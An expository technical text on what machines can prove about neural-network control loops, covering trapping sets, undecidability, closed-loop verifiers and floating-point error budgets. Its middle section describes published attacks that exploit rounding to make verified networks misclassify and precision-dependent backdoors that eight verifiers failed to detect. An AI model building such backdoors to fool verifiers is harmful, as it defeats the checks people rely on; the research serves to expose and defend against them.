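Suppose b = −0.01. The state moves from −0.5 to −0.26, −0.14 and −0.08, and approaches the equilibrium −0.02. The interval [−0.6, 0] is a trapping set, because the loop maps it to [−0.31, −0.01]. Its margin is 0.01, the distance from −0.01 to 0. Moving the right end of the interval in either direction would reduce the margin.

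This trapping set is also a certificate for many other loops. On [−0.6, 0] the term ReLU(x) is 0, so its weight has no effect. If we know only that b lies between −0.015 and −0.005 and that the weight of ReLU(−x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the image of the interval still lies between −0.375 and −0.005. The certificate also holds if the sensor reads the state with an error below 0.02, because the network's output is then wrong by less than 0.01, which is within the margin.

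Suppose instead that b = 0.01. The state moves to −0.24, −0.11, −0.045, −0.0125 and 0.00375. Once it is positive, each step multiplies it by 1.5 and adds 0.01. It is about 0.589 at step 13 and 0.893 at step 14, so the loop becomes unsafe at step 14. A machine can confirm this by computing fourteen steps accurately enough.

If b = 0, the state halves at every step and approaches 0 from below. With exact weights, we can prove that the loop is safe because it maps [−½, 0] to [−¼, 0]. But any positive b carries the state past 0. With b = 10⁻⁹, the state becomes positive at step 28 and unsafe at step 77, less than eight seconds after the start if the controller takes ten readings a second. Every finite list of approximations to b = 0 also fits some positive b, so no machine that works from approximations can confirm that the loop is safe.

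The number of steps grows much more slowly here than for the quartic map, which took about 99,000 steps to become unsafe with an offset of 10⁻⁹. Near 0, this loop multiplies positive states by 1.5, whereas the quartic map barely moves them. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy in b delays the failure by only about nine steps.

A stored weight such as b can be exactly 0, but if the plant's actuator adds a constant 10⁻⁹ to every input, the effect is the same as b = 10⁻⁹. An error in the actuator's strength is less serious. If the plant adds gu instead of u, with g between 0 and 2, a negative state x becomes (1 − g/2)x, which is still negative. An engineer who could rule out every constant offset, and had to allow only for errors in g, could prove that the loop is safe, but a name of the plant does not contain the information needed to rule out an offset.

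### What exact weights leave undecided

Knowing the weights exactly settles the case b = 0, but it does not give a general method. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability is undecidable even if the plant only passes on the network's output, so that P(x, u) = u. The result still holds when the network has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and the loop starts from a single known state.

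The proof simulates a two-counter machine, which runs a program of numbered lines and stores two whole numbers, the counters c₀ and c₁, which start at 0. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a nonzero counter, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop the machine. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the machine stops. The loop's state is the triple (p, c₀, c₁), where p is the current line number, and the network computes the next triple.

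The network needs a switch a for each line ℓ, which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 if p is any other whole number. One formula for such a switch is

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p)).

To add 1 to c₀, the network adds a to both c₀ and p. To subtract 1, it replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a) and adds a to p. To jump to line m when c₀ is 0, it can compute z = ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 exactly when line ℓ is active and c₀ is 0. It then replaces p with p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z, which equals m if the jump takes place and ℓ + 1 if line ℓ is active but c₀ is positive.

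The network evaluates all the lines in parallel, and every inactive line returns its inputs unchanged. If a program has k lines and the last one stops the machine, the network has one block for each of the other k − 1 lines. Adding up the blocks' outputs and subtracting the input k − 2 times gives the new triple. The loop reaches a state with p = k − 1 if and only if the machine stops.

For example, suppose line 0 adds 1 to c₀, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is 0, and line 2 stops the machine. The states are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on. The machine never stops, and c₀ grows without limit.

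The result also holds for a network with one hidden layer. Schilling and Zimmermann place the layers of the deep network side by side and store the intermediate results in additional state variables. Seven passes through this network replace one pass through the deep one. A single 1 circulates through seven further variables and marks every seventh pass, so that intermediate results cannot be mistaken for the target. In this version, the loop needs more state variables for longer programs.

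The counters are unbounded, unlike the speeds and positions of a real plant. The simulation depends on exact whole numbers, because the network copies each counter along with any error in it. If noise adds 0.01 to c₀ at every step, the counter is wrong by 1 after a hundred steps. Graça and Zhong's map on an unbounded space corrects such errors by pulling every number towards the nearest whole number. A fixed ReLU network cannot do this in one pass for all whole numbers, because it has only finitely many linear pieces. The theorem therefore limits what algorithms can decide about exact descriptions of loops. For a bounded loop with a robust answer, the parallel search for a trajectory and a trapping set still halts.

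With exact data, reachability is semi-decidable for a large class of plants. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, an algorithm can compute exactly the set of states reachable after 1, 2, 3, … steps and compare it with the target. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to every plant that a finite automaton can describe by reading the digits of the states. These plants include systems that switch between several linear rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control. The target may be a single point, although a machine with approximate data could never confirm that the system reaches it.

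If the weights are known exactly and the plant, like the network, is piecewise linear, safety over a fixed number of steps is decidable. The plant min(1, x + u) is a small network, since min(1, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − y), so k steps of the loop form one network about k times as large. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that checking the outputs of such a network over a polyhedron of inputs is in co-NP, the class of problems in which a short certificate can prove a "no". Here the certificate lists the linear piece each neuron uses and the output condition that fails, and checking it only requires solving a system of linear inequalities.

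### What a margin of 0.01 costs

For b = −0.01, we found the trapping set [−0.6, 0] by looking at the formula. The cell automaton finds one without this step. With cells of side 1/n, its links allow errors of up to (3K/2 + 4)/n, which is 6.25/n for K = 1.5. For every n above 625, this is below the margin of 0.01, so the automaton has no path from −½ to an unsafe state.

In this loop, slightly larger cells are enough. A cell to the left of 0 has its centre at −1/(2n) or below, and the loop sends that centre to at most −0.01 − 1/(4n). The computed image may be too high by 1/n, and the links extend (K + 2)/n = 3.5/n further. The links therefore reach at most −0.01 + 4.25/n, so none crosses 0 when n is above 450. For n just above 450, the interval [−1, 1] has about 900 cells, which a computer can search almost immediately.

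With six state variables and cells of the same side length, there are 900⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, cells. A computer that examines a billion cells a second would need about 17 years to visit each one once. The search could reuse a small amount of memory, as in the proof of the PSPACE bound, but it would then take even longer. A smaller margin also requires more cells. If b is −0.001 instead of −0.01, the number of cells increases tenfold in one dimension and a millionfold in six.

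Checking a proposed trapping set takes less computation. The general test for a list of boxes succeeds if the margin exceeds (K/2 + 2)s, where s is the side of the cells. With K = 1.5, dividing [−0.6, 0] into 166 cells is enough. Because the loop is linear on this interval, we can also check it using only the images of the two endpoints, which determine the image of the whole interval.

Such a check works even when the controller's weights are secret. Suppose we know only that Λ is at most 1, and we measure the controller's output at 121 points spaced 0.005 apart from −0.6 to 0. Every state in the interval is within 0.0025 of one of these points, so the measurements confine u to an interval of length 0.005 at every state. That length is less than the margin, so we can prove from the measurements and the plant's formula that the loop is safe forever.

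Without a bound on Λ, no finite number of measurements is enough, because the output could have a narrow peak between two measured points. Boche and colleagues prove a related limit on learning, that for any computable learning method and any fixed number of examples, there is a network with computable weights that the method does not reproduce exactly. If the weights have a known bound, however, a method exists that reproduces the network to any required accuracy in a neighbourhood of each example.

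### Questions a machine can and cannot settle

In every row of the table except the last, the plant and the network are both continuous. The states stay in a closed, bounded box, and a machine receives names of the plant, the network and the compact set of initial states.

| Question | When a machine can confirm "yes" | When a machine can confirm "no" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loop ever reach the open set U? | Whenever it is true | If no point of the closure of U is chain-reachable | A state inside U stays inside after a small enough change in the loop. |
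| Does the loop avoid the closed set A for k steps? | Whenever it is true | If a trajectory enters the interior of A by step k | The set reached by step k is computable from both sides. |
| Does the loop avoid A for ever? | If no point of A is chain-reachable | If a trajectory enters the interior of A | Only a trapping set covers infinitely many steps. |
| Does the loop keep a given closed set C inside itself, with a margin? | Whenever it is true | If the loop sends some state of C outside C | Finitely many boxes cover C, and one step is enough. |
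| Does it do so if the image touches the edge of C from inside? | Never | Never, because the answer is "yes" | A tiny change pushes the image over the edge. |
| Does the loop reach exactly the point p from a given state? | Never | If p is not chain-reachable | A tiny change makes the trajectory miss p. |
| Does the state converge to exactly the point p? | Never | For example, if it enters a trapping set whose closure excludes p | A tiny change moves the equilibrium away from p. |
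| Any of these questions, if the controller picks the largest of several scores | Only if the answer does not depend on how it breaks ties | Only if the answer does not depend on how it breaks ties | The controller's output jumps where two scores are equal. |

The loop with b = 0 illustrates several rows of the table. A machine can confirm that the loop avoids the unsafe states for any given number of steps, but not that it avoids them forever. It cannot confirm that the loop keeps [−0.6, 0] inside itself, because the endpoint 0 maps to itself. It also cannot confirm that the state converges to 0. The state never reaches 0 exactly, but the machine cannot confirm this either, because 0 is chain-reachable.

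Knowing more about the loop can change an entry in the table. With b = 0.01, the state reaches the stop at step 15 and stays at exactly 1. A machine given the formula min(1, x + u) can confirm this by checking that x + u is greater than 1. A machine given only a name of the plant must allow for a stop at 0.999999, so it can never confirm that the state is exactly 1.

Confirming convergence also depends on such knowledge. With b = −0.01, the loop halves all distances on [−0.6, 0], so the state converges to an equilibrium there. If we know the formula and have intervals for the weights, we can confirm that the state converges to some equilibrium, although we can locate that equilibrium only approximately. For instance, if the weight of ReLU(−x) is between 0.4 and 0.6, the loop multiplies distances by at most 0.6. A name of the loop as a continuous map isn't enough to confirm convergence, because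 the same boxes also fit maps with tiny ripples near −0.02, on which the state could alternate between two values forever.

For engineering purposes, it is usually enough for the state to enter a small region around the target and stay there. A machine can confirm this if the region is a trapping set for the states that enter it. In the example, the loop maps [−0.03, −0.01] to [−0.025, −0.015], and the trajectory from −½ enters this interval at step 6. Both facts remain true under small changes in the weights.

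The table assumes that the controller is fixed. Before training one, an engineer may ask whether some sequence of permitted inputs can keep the plant safe. Collins calls the set of states from which this is possible the viability kernel. A machine can confirm that a state lies outside the kernel, but it can confirm that a state lies inside only if the state belongs to a smaller set, the robust viability kernel.

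For example, let the plant's next state be x′ = 2x + u, with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the safe states run from −½ to ½. From x = 0.1, the input −0.1 brings the state back to 0.1. From any larger x, even this input lets the state grow until it leaves the safe range. The viability kernel is therefore [−0.1, 0.1]. A machine can confirm that a controller could keep the plant safe from 0.09 and that none could do so from 0.11. For 0.1 it can confirm neither answer, whichever network is used.

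### Controllers that choose between actions

Many networks compute a score for each possible action and select the highest-scoring one. The scores are continuous functions of the state, but the selected action is not. Zhou and colleagues prove that a classifier that assigns one of finitely many classes to each point of a box is discontinuous unless it assigns the same class to every point. Any other classifier is therefore not computable, just as no machine can decide a non-trivial yes-or-no question about an arbitrary real number.

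For other sets of inputs, Boche and colleagues prove that a classifier is computable if and only if each of its classes is semi-decidable among the permitted inputs. This rules out any two classes whose distance is 0. But if one class is the interval (0, 1) and the other is (2, 3), a machine can separate them by comparing the input with 1.5. The network that produces the scores is a continuous map, so the difficulty arises only in the final choice.

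In a control loop, a tie can affect the next state. Suppose the plant is again min(1, x + u), and the controller computes the scores x and −x. It selects u = 0.1 if x is larger and u = −0.1 if −x is larger. At the initial state 0 the scores are equal, so the next state is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an arbitrarily small error in the initial state determines which. No machine can compute the next state from approximations of 0, although a machine can do so from approximations of any other initial state.

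Zhou and colleagues show that every classifier has a tightest robust approximation, which returns a set of classes instead of a single class. For the controller in the example, it returns both actions at 0 and one action everywhere else. This corresponds to the upper interpretation of switching systems, which follows every possible continuation. Starting from 0, the state is then at most 0.7 after seven steps, so a machine can confirm that it stays below ¾ until then, whichever action the controller selects first. At step 8 the state may be 0.8 or −0.8, so the machine can no longer confirm either that the loop avoids the states from ¾ upwards or that it reaches them.

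Wurm points out that finding the largest score may be difficult even with exact weights. If the activation function uses exponentials, comparing two scores can require deciding whether two complicated expressions are equal, and no known algorithm can always do this. With ReLU, rational weights and rational inputs, the scores are rational numbers, which are easy to compare.

A monitor that recognises when the controller's choice is unreliable and hands control to a person cannot always be built. Boche and colleagues consider a function f that no machine can compute, a computable approximation to it, and a monitor that reports for each input whether the approximation's error is below some ε. They prove that on a connected set of inputs such a monitor can exist only if some computable function approximates f to within ε everywhere. If f selects between two numbered actions, no computable function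 does this for any ε below ½, so the monitor cannot exist.

A monitor can be useful even if it sometimes gives no answer. As an example, Boche and colleagues approximate the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, by (2/π) arctan x. For each ε below 1 there is a number x₀ such that the error is below ε exactly when x is below −x₀ or above x₀. A machine can confirm that an input lies in one of these two ranges. A controller could act only after such a confirmation and hand over control if none arrives within a time limit, though some handovers would be unnecessary.

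Another way to avoid ties is to quantize the inputs, replacing each measurement with one of finitely many values. Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of quantized inputs is computable, because a program can store the answers in a table. For example, a sensor that reports gaps from 0 to 100 metres in whole centimetres has only 10,001 possible readings.

The table gives answers about the readings, not about the gaps themselves. Suppose a car should brake when the gap is below 20.2 metres, but its sensor rounds to whole metres. For every gap between 19.5 and 20.5 metres, the reading is 20 and the car brakes, although braking is unnecessary between 20.2 and 20.5 metres. Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general where the quantized answer agrees with the original one. In this example, if the gap were exactly 20.2 metres, a machine could never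 determine whether the braking was necessary, however precise its measurements became.

### What closed-loop verifiers establish

Verification programs avoid dividing the whole state space into cells by computing bounds for large regions at once. In the example with b = −0.01, simple interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too wide for this. If x lies in [−0.6, 0], then u lies in [−0.01, 0.29]. Adding the two intervals gives [−0.61, 0.29] for x + u, which is not contained in [−0.6, 0]. The addition does not account for u being large only when x is low.

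Linear bounds preserve the connection between the state x and the network's output u. On [−0.6, 0], u is exactly −0.01 − x/2, so x + u is x/2 − 0.01, which lies between −0.31 and −0.01. If a region contains both positive and negative states, a program can enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the region at 0 and treats the two parts separately. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

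The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way and can process tens of thousands of regions in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to control loops. Given a box of states, the program computes a box that contains all the next states. If the second box lies in the interior of the first, the first is a trapping set, and the loop stays safe forever if it starts anywhere in that set. The program can also check the conditions for a barrier certificate over a whole region.

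To prove convergence, Li and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. At the target itself V cannot decrease, so a strict inequality fails there. They therefore allow a small tolerance. In their example, the program checks that

V(x′) − V(x) + 0.1 V(x) < 10⁻⁶

for all states in a square. Each step then reduces V to less than 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶. If the trajectory stays in the square, V eventually falls below any number greater than 10⁻⁵. The check thus proves that the state comes close to the target and remains there, which is the part of the convergence question that approximate data can settle.

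Other verifiers follow the loop for a fixed number of steps. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, which represents the plant and the network in a single chain of calculations over all the steps. It can split the range of a state at any step, or a neuron's input range at 0. They tested it on twelve problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. In these problems the loop has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way.

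Eight of the twelve requirements hold, and CLIPPER certified six of them. For the four that do not hold, it computed bounds on the reachable states. CLIPPER took half a second on the adaptive cruise control problem, which has six state variables and 50 steps, and more than 14 minutes on a navigation problem with four variables and 30 steps. The established tool CORA solved eight problems and was faster than CLIPPER on three of them. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor problem, which has twelve variables, or the problem of two spacecraft docking.

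If CLIPPER's bounds overlap the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may still be safe. If the bounds avoid the unsafe set, the proof covers only the stated number of steps. In the example loop with b = 10⁻⁹, the state is only about 0.000016 after 50 steps. A verifier could correctly certify that this loop avoids the unsafe states for 50 steps, even though it becomes unsafe 27 steps later.

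The proofs also concern a simplified plant. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps, as the competition's organisers recommend, and they note that the resulting loop behaves differently. Their model allows a disturbance in the velocity at every step, which could be used to cover the difference. If the top speed is M, the step length is h and the velocity has Lipschitz constant K for a fixed input, a disturbance of up to KMh/2 covers the error of an Euler step. A certificate for the model with this disturbance would then also hold for the continuous plant at the sampling times, but not necessarily between them.

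*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes reachable sets exactly rather than through bounds. It models both the plant and the controller as recurrent ReLU networks, which store information from earlier steps. The method represents each ReLU with a binary variable that selects one of its two linear pieces. It gives the exact set of states after t steps and the exact set of initial states that lead to a given target in t steps. An engineer can take the unsafe states as the target to find the initial states that lead to them.

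The number of two-valued variables grows with the number of steps, and so does the computation required. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit how many are used. To stay within the limit, the program replaces the two pieces of some neurons with a simple convex region, choosing the neurons where this loses the least accuracy. The resulting set may include unreachable states, but it contains every reachable one, so it can still be used to prove safety for the chosen number of steps.

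Without this simplification, the method can even decide whether the reachable set touches an unsafe set at a single point. That answer is correct for the two networks with exactly the given weights. But the plant's network only approximates a physical device, so a slightly different network would fit the same measurements and could lead to the opposite answer.

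## What rounding in the deployed controller does to a safety proof

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on the real numbers. The processor running it stores numbers with limited digits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) traces part of this gap to ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive a network. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in one sentence that doesn't specify the order of the additions, although the order affects the rounded result.

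### An error budget for one step

Finite precision affects a control loop in three ways. Engineers know the plant's parameters and current state only from measurements, the controller's memory holds rounded weights, and the processor rounds again while it evaluates the network. A trapping set concerns a single step of the loop, so we can express each effect as an error per step and add them up. Suppose that

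- the plant's next state differs from the model's prediction P(x, u) by at most a,
- the sensor reading differs from the true state x by at most s,
- rounding the stored weights changes the network's output by at most w,
- rounding during the calculation changes the output by at most r.

Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the exact network N, and suppose that a change in the input changes the plant's next state by at most B times as much. The exact network's output for the reading is within Λs of N(x), so the command u that the processor sends is within Λs + w + r of N(x). The true next state is therefore within

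a + B(Λs + w + r)

of P(x, N(x)), the next state of the ideal loop. If this sum is smaller than the margin of a trapping set (the distance from the set's image to the states outside it), every step that starts in the set also ends in it, and the loop never leaves. The four bounds must hold for all states in the set and all readings within s of it. The errors themselves may vary in any way from step to step.

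Take the ReLU loop with plant min(1, x + u) and controller b + ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x), now with b = −0.005. It maps [−0.6, 0] to [−0.305, −0.005], so this trapping set has a margin of 0.005. Here B = 1 and Λ = ½. If the controller works with multiples of 1/1024, the budget might look like this:

| Source of error | Assumption | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The actuator adds an offset of at most 0.002 | 0.0020 |
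| State measurement | The reading is wrong by at most 0.002, which the controller halves | 0.0010 |
| Stored weights | The bias becomes −5/1024, or about −0.00488 | 0.0001 |
| Arithmetic | The processor rounds one product to the nearest 1/1024 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | 0.0036 |

The total is below 0.005, so the loop stays in the trapping set forever. An engineer could use the remaining 0.0014 for a cheaper sensor or a shorter number format.

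If the controller stores its weights in steps of 1/64, the nearest available number to −0.005 is 0. The stored bias alone is then off by 0.005, which is not smaller than the margin, so the certificate no longer holds. With b = 0, no machine can confirm safety from approximate data. A processor that always rounds down would instead store −1/64, and the margin would grow to about 0.0156. Whether the certificate still holds therefore depends on the rounding rule, which is not part of the network's formula.

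In larger networks, small errors in the weights add up. If a neuron has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, rounding its weights to the nearest 1/1024 can change its sum by up to 100/2048, or about 0.05.

A single bound for all states can also be too strict. Suppose we know the actuator's strength only to within 1 per cent. The largest command on [−0.6, 0] is 0.295, so the error can reach about 0.003. The error is that large only near −0.6, where the next state is far from the edge of the trapping set. We can therefore compare the error at each state with the distance from the next state to the edge, instead of comparing the sum of the largest errors with the smallest distance.

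### Why a rounded network is a step function

If the sensor reports the state in steps of 1/64, the controller receives the same reading for a whole interval of true states and sends the same command, so the command is a step function of the true state. In the loop with b = 0, suppose the processor also rounds products to the nearest multiple of 1/64, with ties going to the even multiple. Just below the state 3/128, the reading is 1/64, and half of that rounds to 0, so the command is 0. Just above 3/128, the reading is 2/64 and the command is 1/64.

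Such a controller has no Lipschitz constant, because two states can be arbitrarily close while their commands differ by 1/64. The command jumps at the state 3/128, and every computable map is continuous, so no machine can compute the command from a name of that state. The theorems of Collins and of Bournez and colleagues assume a continuous map, so they do not apply directly to the rounded loop.

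Rounding can also hide a fault through a month of testing. If the actuator adds 10⁻⁹ at every step, the loop with b = 0 becomes unsafe at step 77 without rounding. With rounding, the state reaches −1/64 after five steps, and there the command rounds to 0. From then on only the offset moves the state, which takes about 39 million steps to reach 3/128, or 45 days at ten readings a second. The controller then starts to push the state upwards, and it passes ¾ less than a second later.

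The theory applies again if rounding is treated as a perturbation. If the command is always within e of N(x), every trajectory of the deployed loop is also a trajectory of the continuous loop with errors of up to Be per step. A machine can search for trapping sets of the continuous loop, and any trapping set with a margin above Be is also a trapping set for the deployed loop.

A proof that the loop is unsafe must also leave a margin for error. The ReLU loop has Lipschitz constant 1.5, so errors of size e per step can add up to e(1.5ⁿ − 1)/0.5 after n steps. With b = 0.01, the exact state at step 14 is 0.893, which is 0.143 above the unsafe threshold. The deployed loop must therefore become unsafe if the error per step is at most 0.0002.

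An analysis of the exact network may be worthless without a bound on the rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function on the floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, some floating-point network exactly computes the function's values rounded to the number format. This holds even when the activation function is the identity, although in exact arithmetic such a network can compute only affine functions.

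### Attacks on verified networks

Verifiers for image classifiers usually try to prove that a network assigns the same class to every image within ε of a given one. Each proof covers a single evaluation of the network, not repeated evaluations in a loop. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find images that the running program classifies differently from what the proof guarantees.

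They start from continuity. Suppose a continuous network robustly assigns some image to a class, but does not assign every image to it. As that image changes gradually into one outside the class, the network's worst-case lead for the class goes from positive to negative, passing through arbitrarily small positive values. For some images, then, the exact network is robust, but by a margin smaller than the rounding error.

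To find such images, Jia and Rinard darkened a test image until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified it. They then used MIPVerify to find the image within ε of the darkened one that came closest to another class, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to try to make the program misclassify it. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network operations, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with a fast convolution algorithm that has larger rounding errors, compared with 8 of 64 with ordinary matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

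Jia and Rinard reject the workaround of proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding errors stay within the difference.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. One of their detector neurons adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The exact sum is 1, which 64-bit floating-point arithmetic computes correctly. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and the format has only 24. The detector's value determines whether the rest of the network works normally or gives wrong answers.

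They inserted detectors into a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small changes in its input. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers, and another did the reverse. The accuracy of three further versions depended on the order of the additions, which varies with the software library, the hardware and the number of images processed at once. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of these scored 0.11 per cent on images processed one at a time and 98.11 per cent on batches of ten.

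Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, some in several configurations. None detected the sensitivity to precision. Every verifier found the easiest order-dependent backdoor, four found the intermediate one, and none found the hardest. The hardest backdoor never took effect in the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, but some orders of addition would trigger it. They also prove that interval bounds are reliable if the verifier follows the deployed program's exact order of additions, precision and rounding. This guarantee fails if the order can vary.

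A cruder bound holds for any order of addition. If a processor adds n numbers in the 32-bit format and rounds each sum to the nearest available number, the total error is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, as long as no result is too large for the format. For 100 numbers of size at most 1, the bound is about 0.0006. For the detector neuron it is about 4, more than the signal of 1 that triggers the backdoor, so an error budget that included this bound would not certify the manipulated network.

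### Checking one evaluation of the deployed network

One remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code for which the correct verdict was known. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases and an incorrect one in 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

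Rounding can cause difficulty even in a single activation function. SoftSign, which sends x to x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues found that with 32-bit numbers it sends 15 to 0.9375 but the slightly larger 15.0000029 to about 0.93749994.

Another approach keeps the analysis of the exact network and adds a bound on rounding. A Lipschitz-based certifier accepts an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, where L bounds how fast the lead can change. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested such a certifier, which had been formally verified for exact arithmetic, on three ordinary networks and found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

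Murray then added 10⁶ to the output of every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently, so those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

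Murray's own certifier also requires the lead to cover the largest possible rounding error at any input within ε of the image. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted and took milliseconds per image. The stricter test removed few certificates, except on a network for small colour photographs, where Murray regained most of them by measuring how the network's 64-bit execution behaves and using this to tighten the proven bound. The method covers one evaluation, but it has the same structure as the error budget, with a Lipschitz constant for the exact network and a separate term for rounding.

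Quantized networks use a small, fixed set of numbers for their weights and calculations, which permits exact analysis. Jia and Rinard describe a way to remove rounding errors. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, the exact result is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the program's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact result.

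Exact verification remains hard in the worst case. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study the problem of deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear conditions leads to an output that satisfies others. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for quantized networks, as it is for networks with exact rational weights. It is in NP because an input with finitely many digits serves as a certificate, and a program can check it by running the network.

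An earlier result suggested that quantization makes verification PSPACE-hard, but Alsmann and colleagues point out that it allowed conditions on individual bits. With such conditions, verification is still NP-complete for a network that is already quantized. It becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic if the number of bits is part of the input and can be exponentially larger than its written length. These results also concern one evaluation of the network.

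### Proofs for the whole loop

A physical plant does not round its state, so a proof for the whole loop has to combine a rounded controller with continuous motion.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this for unlimited time, allowing bounded errors in the sensors, the network's arithmetic and the actuators. Its simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which chooses a speed v and keeps it for up to T seconds. If the robot can only move towards the wall, any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p is safe in exact arithmetic. But at p = 0 the only safe speed is exactly 0, so any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because the errors can still add up until the robot hits the wall.

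The robot can withstand errors if it can also move backwards. With T = 1, one of the controllers that Teuber and colleagues consider chooses the speed

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, the robot stands still at the wall, which leaves no margin for error. With M = 9.5, it backs away at speed 0.5. This second controller has been proved safe if the distance reading and the speed are each wrong by up to 0.25. At the wall, the worst case is a reading of 0.25 instead of 0, which gives a speed of about −0.256. An error of 0.25 in the speed still leaves the robot moving away at about 0.006.

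A program then uses the proven error bound to generate fixed-point code. For the robot, a version with 32-bit numbers had an error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶ and took 68 processor cycles. Since the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, numbers of at most 17 bits are enough, and the calculation then takes 30 cycles.

Teuber and colleagues applied the same method to a cruise control network with 256 neurons and more than 12,000 parameters. They first had to revise the rules for permitted accelerations, because the original safety proof allowed situations in which only braking at exactly full strength would prevent a crash. They then proved that the network is safe with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with about two minutes for exact arithmetic and the original rules.

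A second cruise control network chooses between full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration. Rounding can always change its choice where two scores are nearly equal, but the proof shows that the choice remains safe there for errors up to 0.01. Teuber and colleagues also verified two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. For all of these systems, the method requires a model of the plant and a set of permitted commands already proved safe in exact arithmetic.

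*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) considers controllers that round their inputs and select from finitely many actions. Rounding divides the state space into regions, within each of which the controller applies one action, so a verifier does not need to bound the activations inside a network. Starting from boxes of initial states, the method repeatedly computes boxes that contain all the next states of the whole control loop. If it cannot prove safety, it uses the failed analysis to derive constraints for repairing the controller.

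### Where the error bounds come from

The stored weights and the number format are known exactly, so a computer can prove bounds on w and r. Some methods also use measurements. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone has run a network correctly, combines proven bounds on floating-point error with tighter thresholds taken from observed runs. These thresholds help detect suspicious results, but a safety proof needs a bound that also covers unobserved runs.

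The plant and its sensors have no exact description from which to compute a and s. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analyse whole loops over a limited time, including an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. They assume a bound on the error in each state estimate, and note that one can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error that occurs in operation. But one cannot calculate in advance how large that bound must be, and a generous bound may exceed the margin.

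Suppose an engineer tests the actuator of the ReLU loop 10,000 times and never finds an offset above 0.002. If the tests are independent and conditions do not change, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that larger offsets occur in at most about 0.03 per cent of steps. At ten steps a second, that could still be about eleven an hour. A single larger offset need not be dangerous, because near its equilibrium at −0.01 the loop can absorb an error of almost 0.01. But the certificate depends on the bound holding at every step, which no number of successful tests can prove.

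A monitor can refute the assumed bounds while the loop is running. If the offset is at most 0.002 and each reading is wrong by at most 0.002, the next reading can differ from the current reading plus the command by at most 0.006. A larger difference proves that at least one bound is wrong, but never finding one, however long the monitor runs, does not prove the bounds correct.
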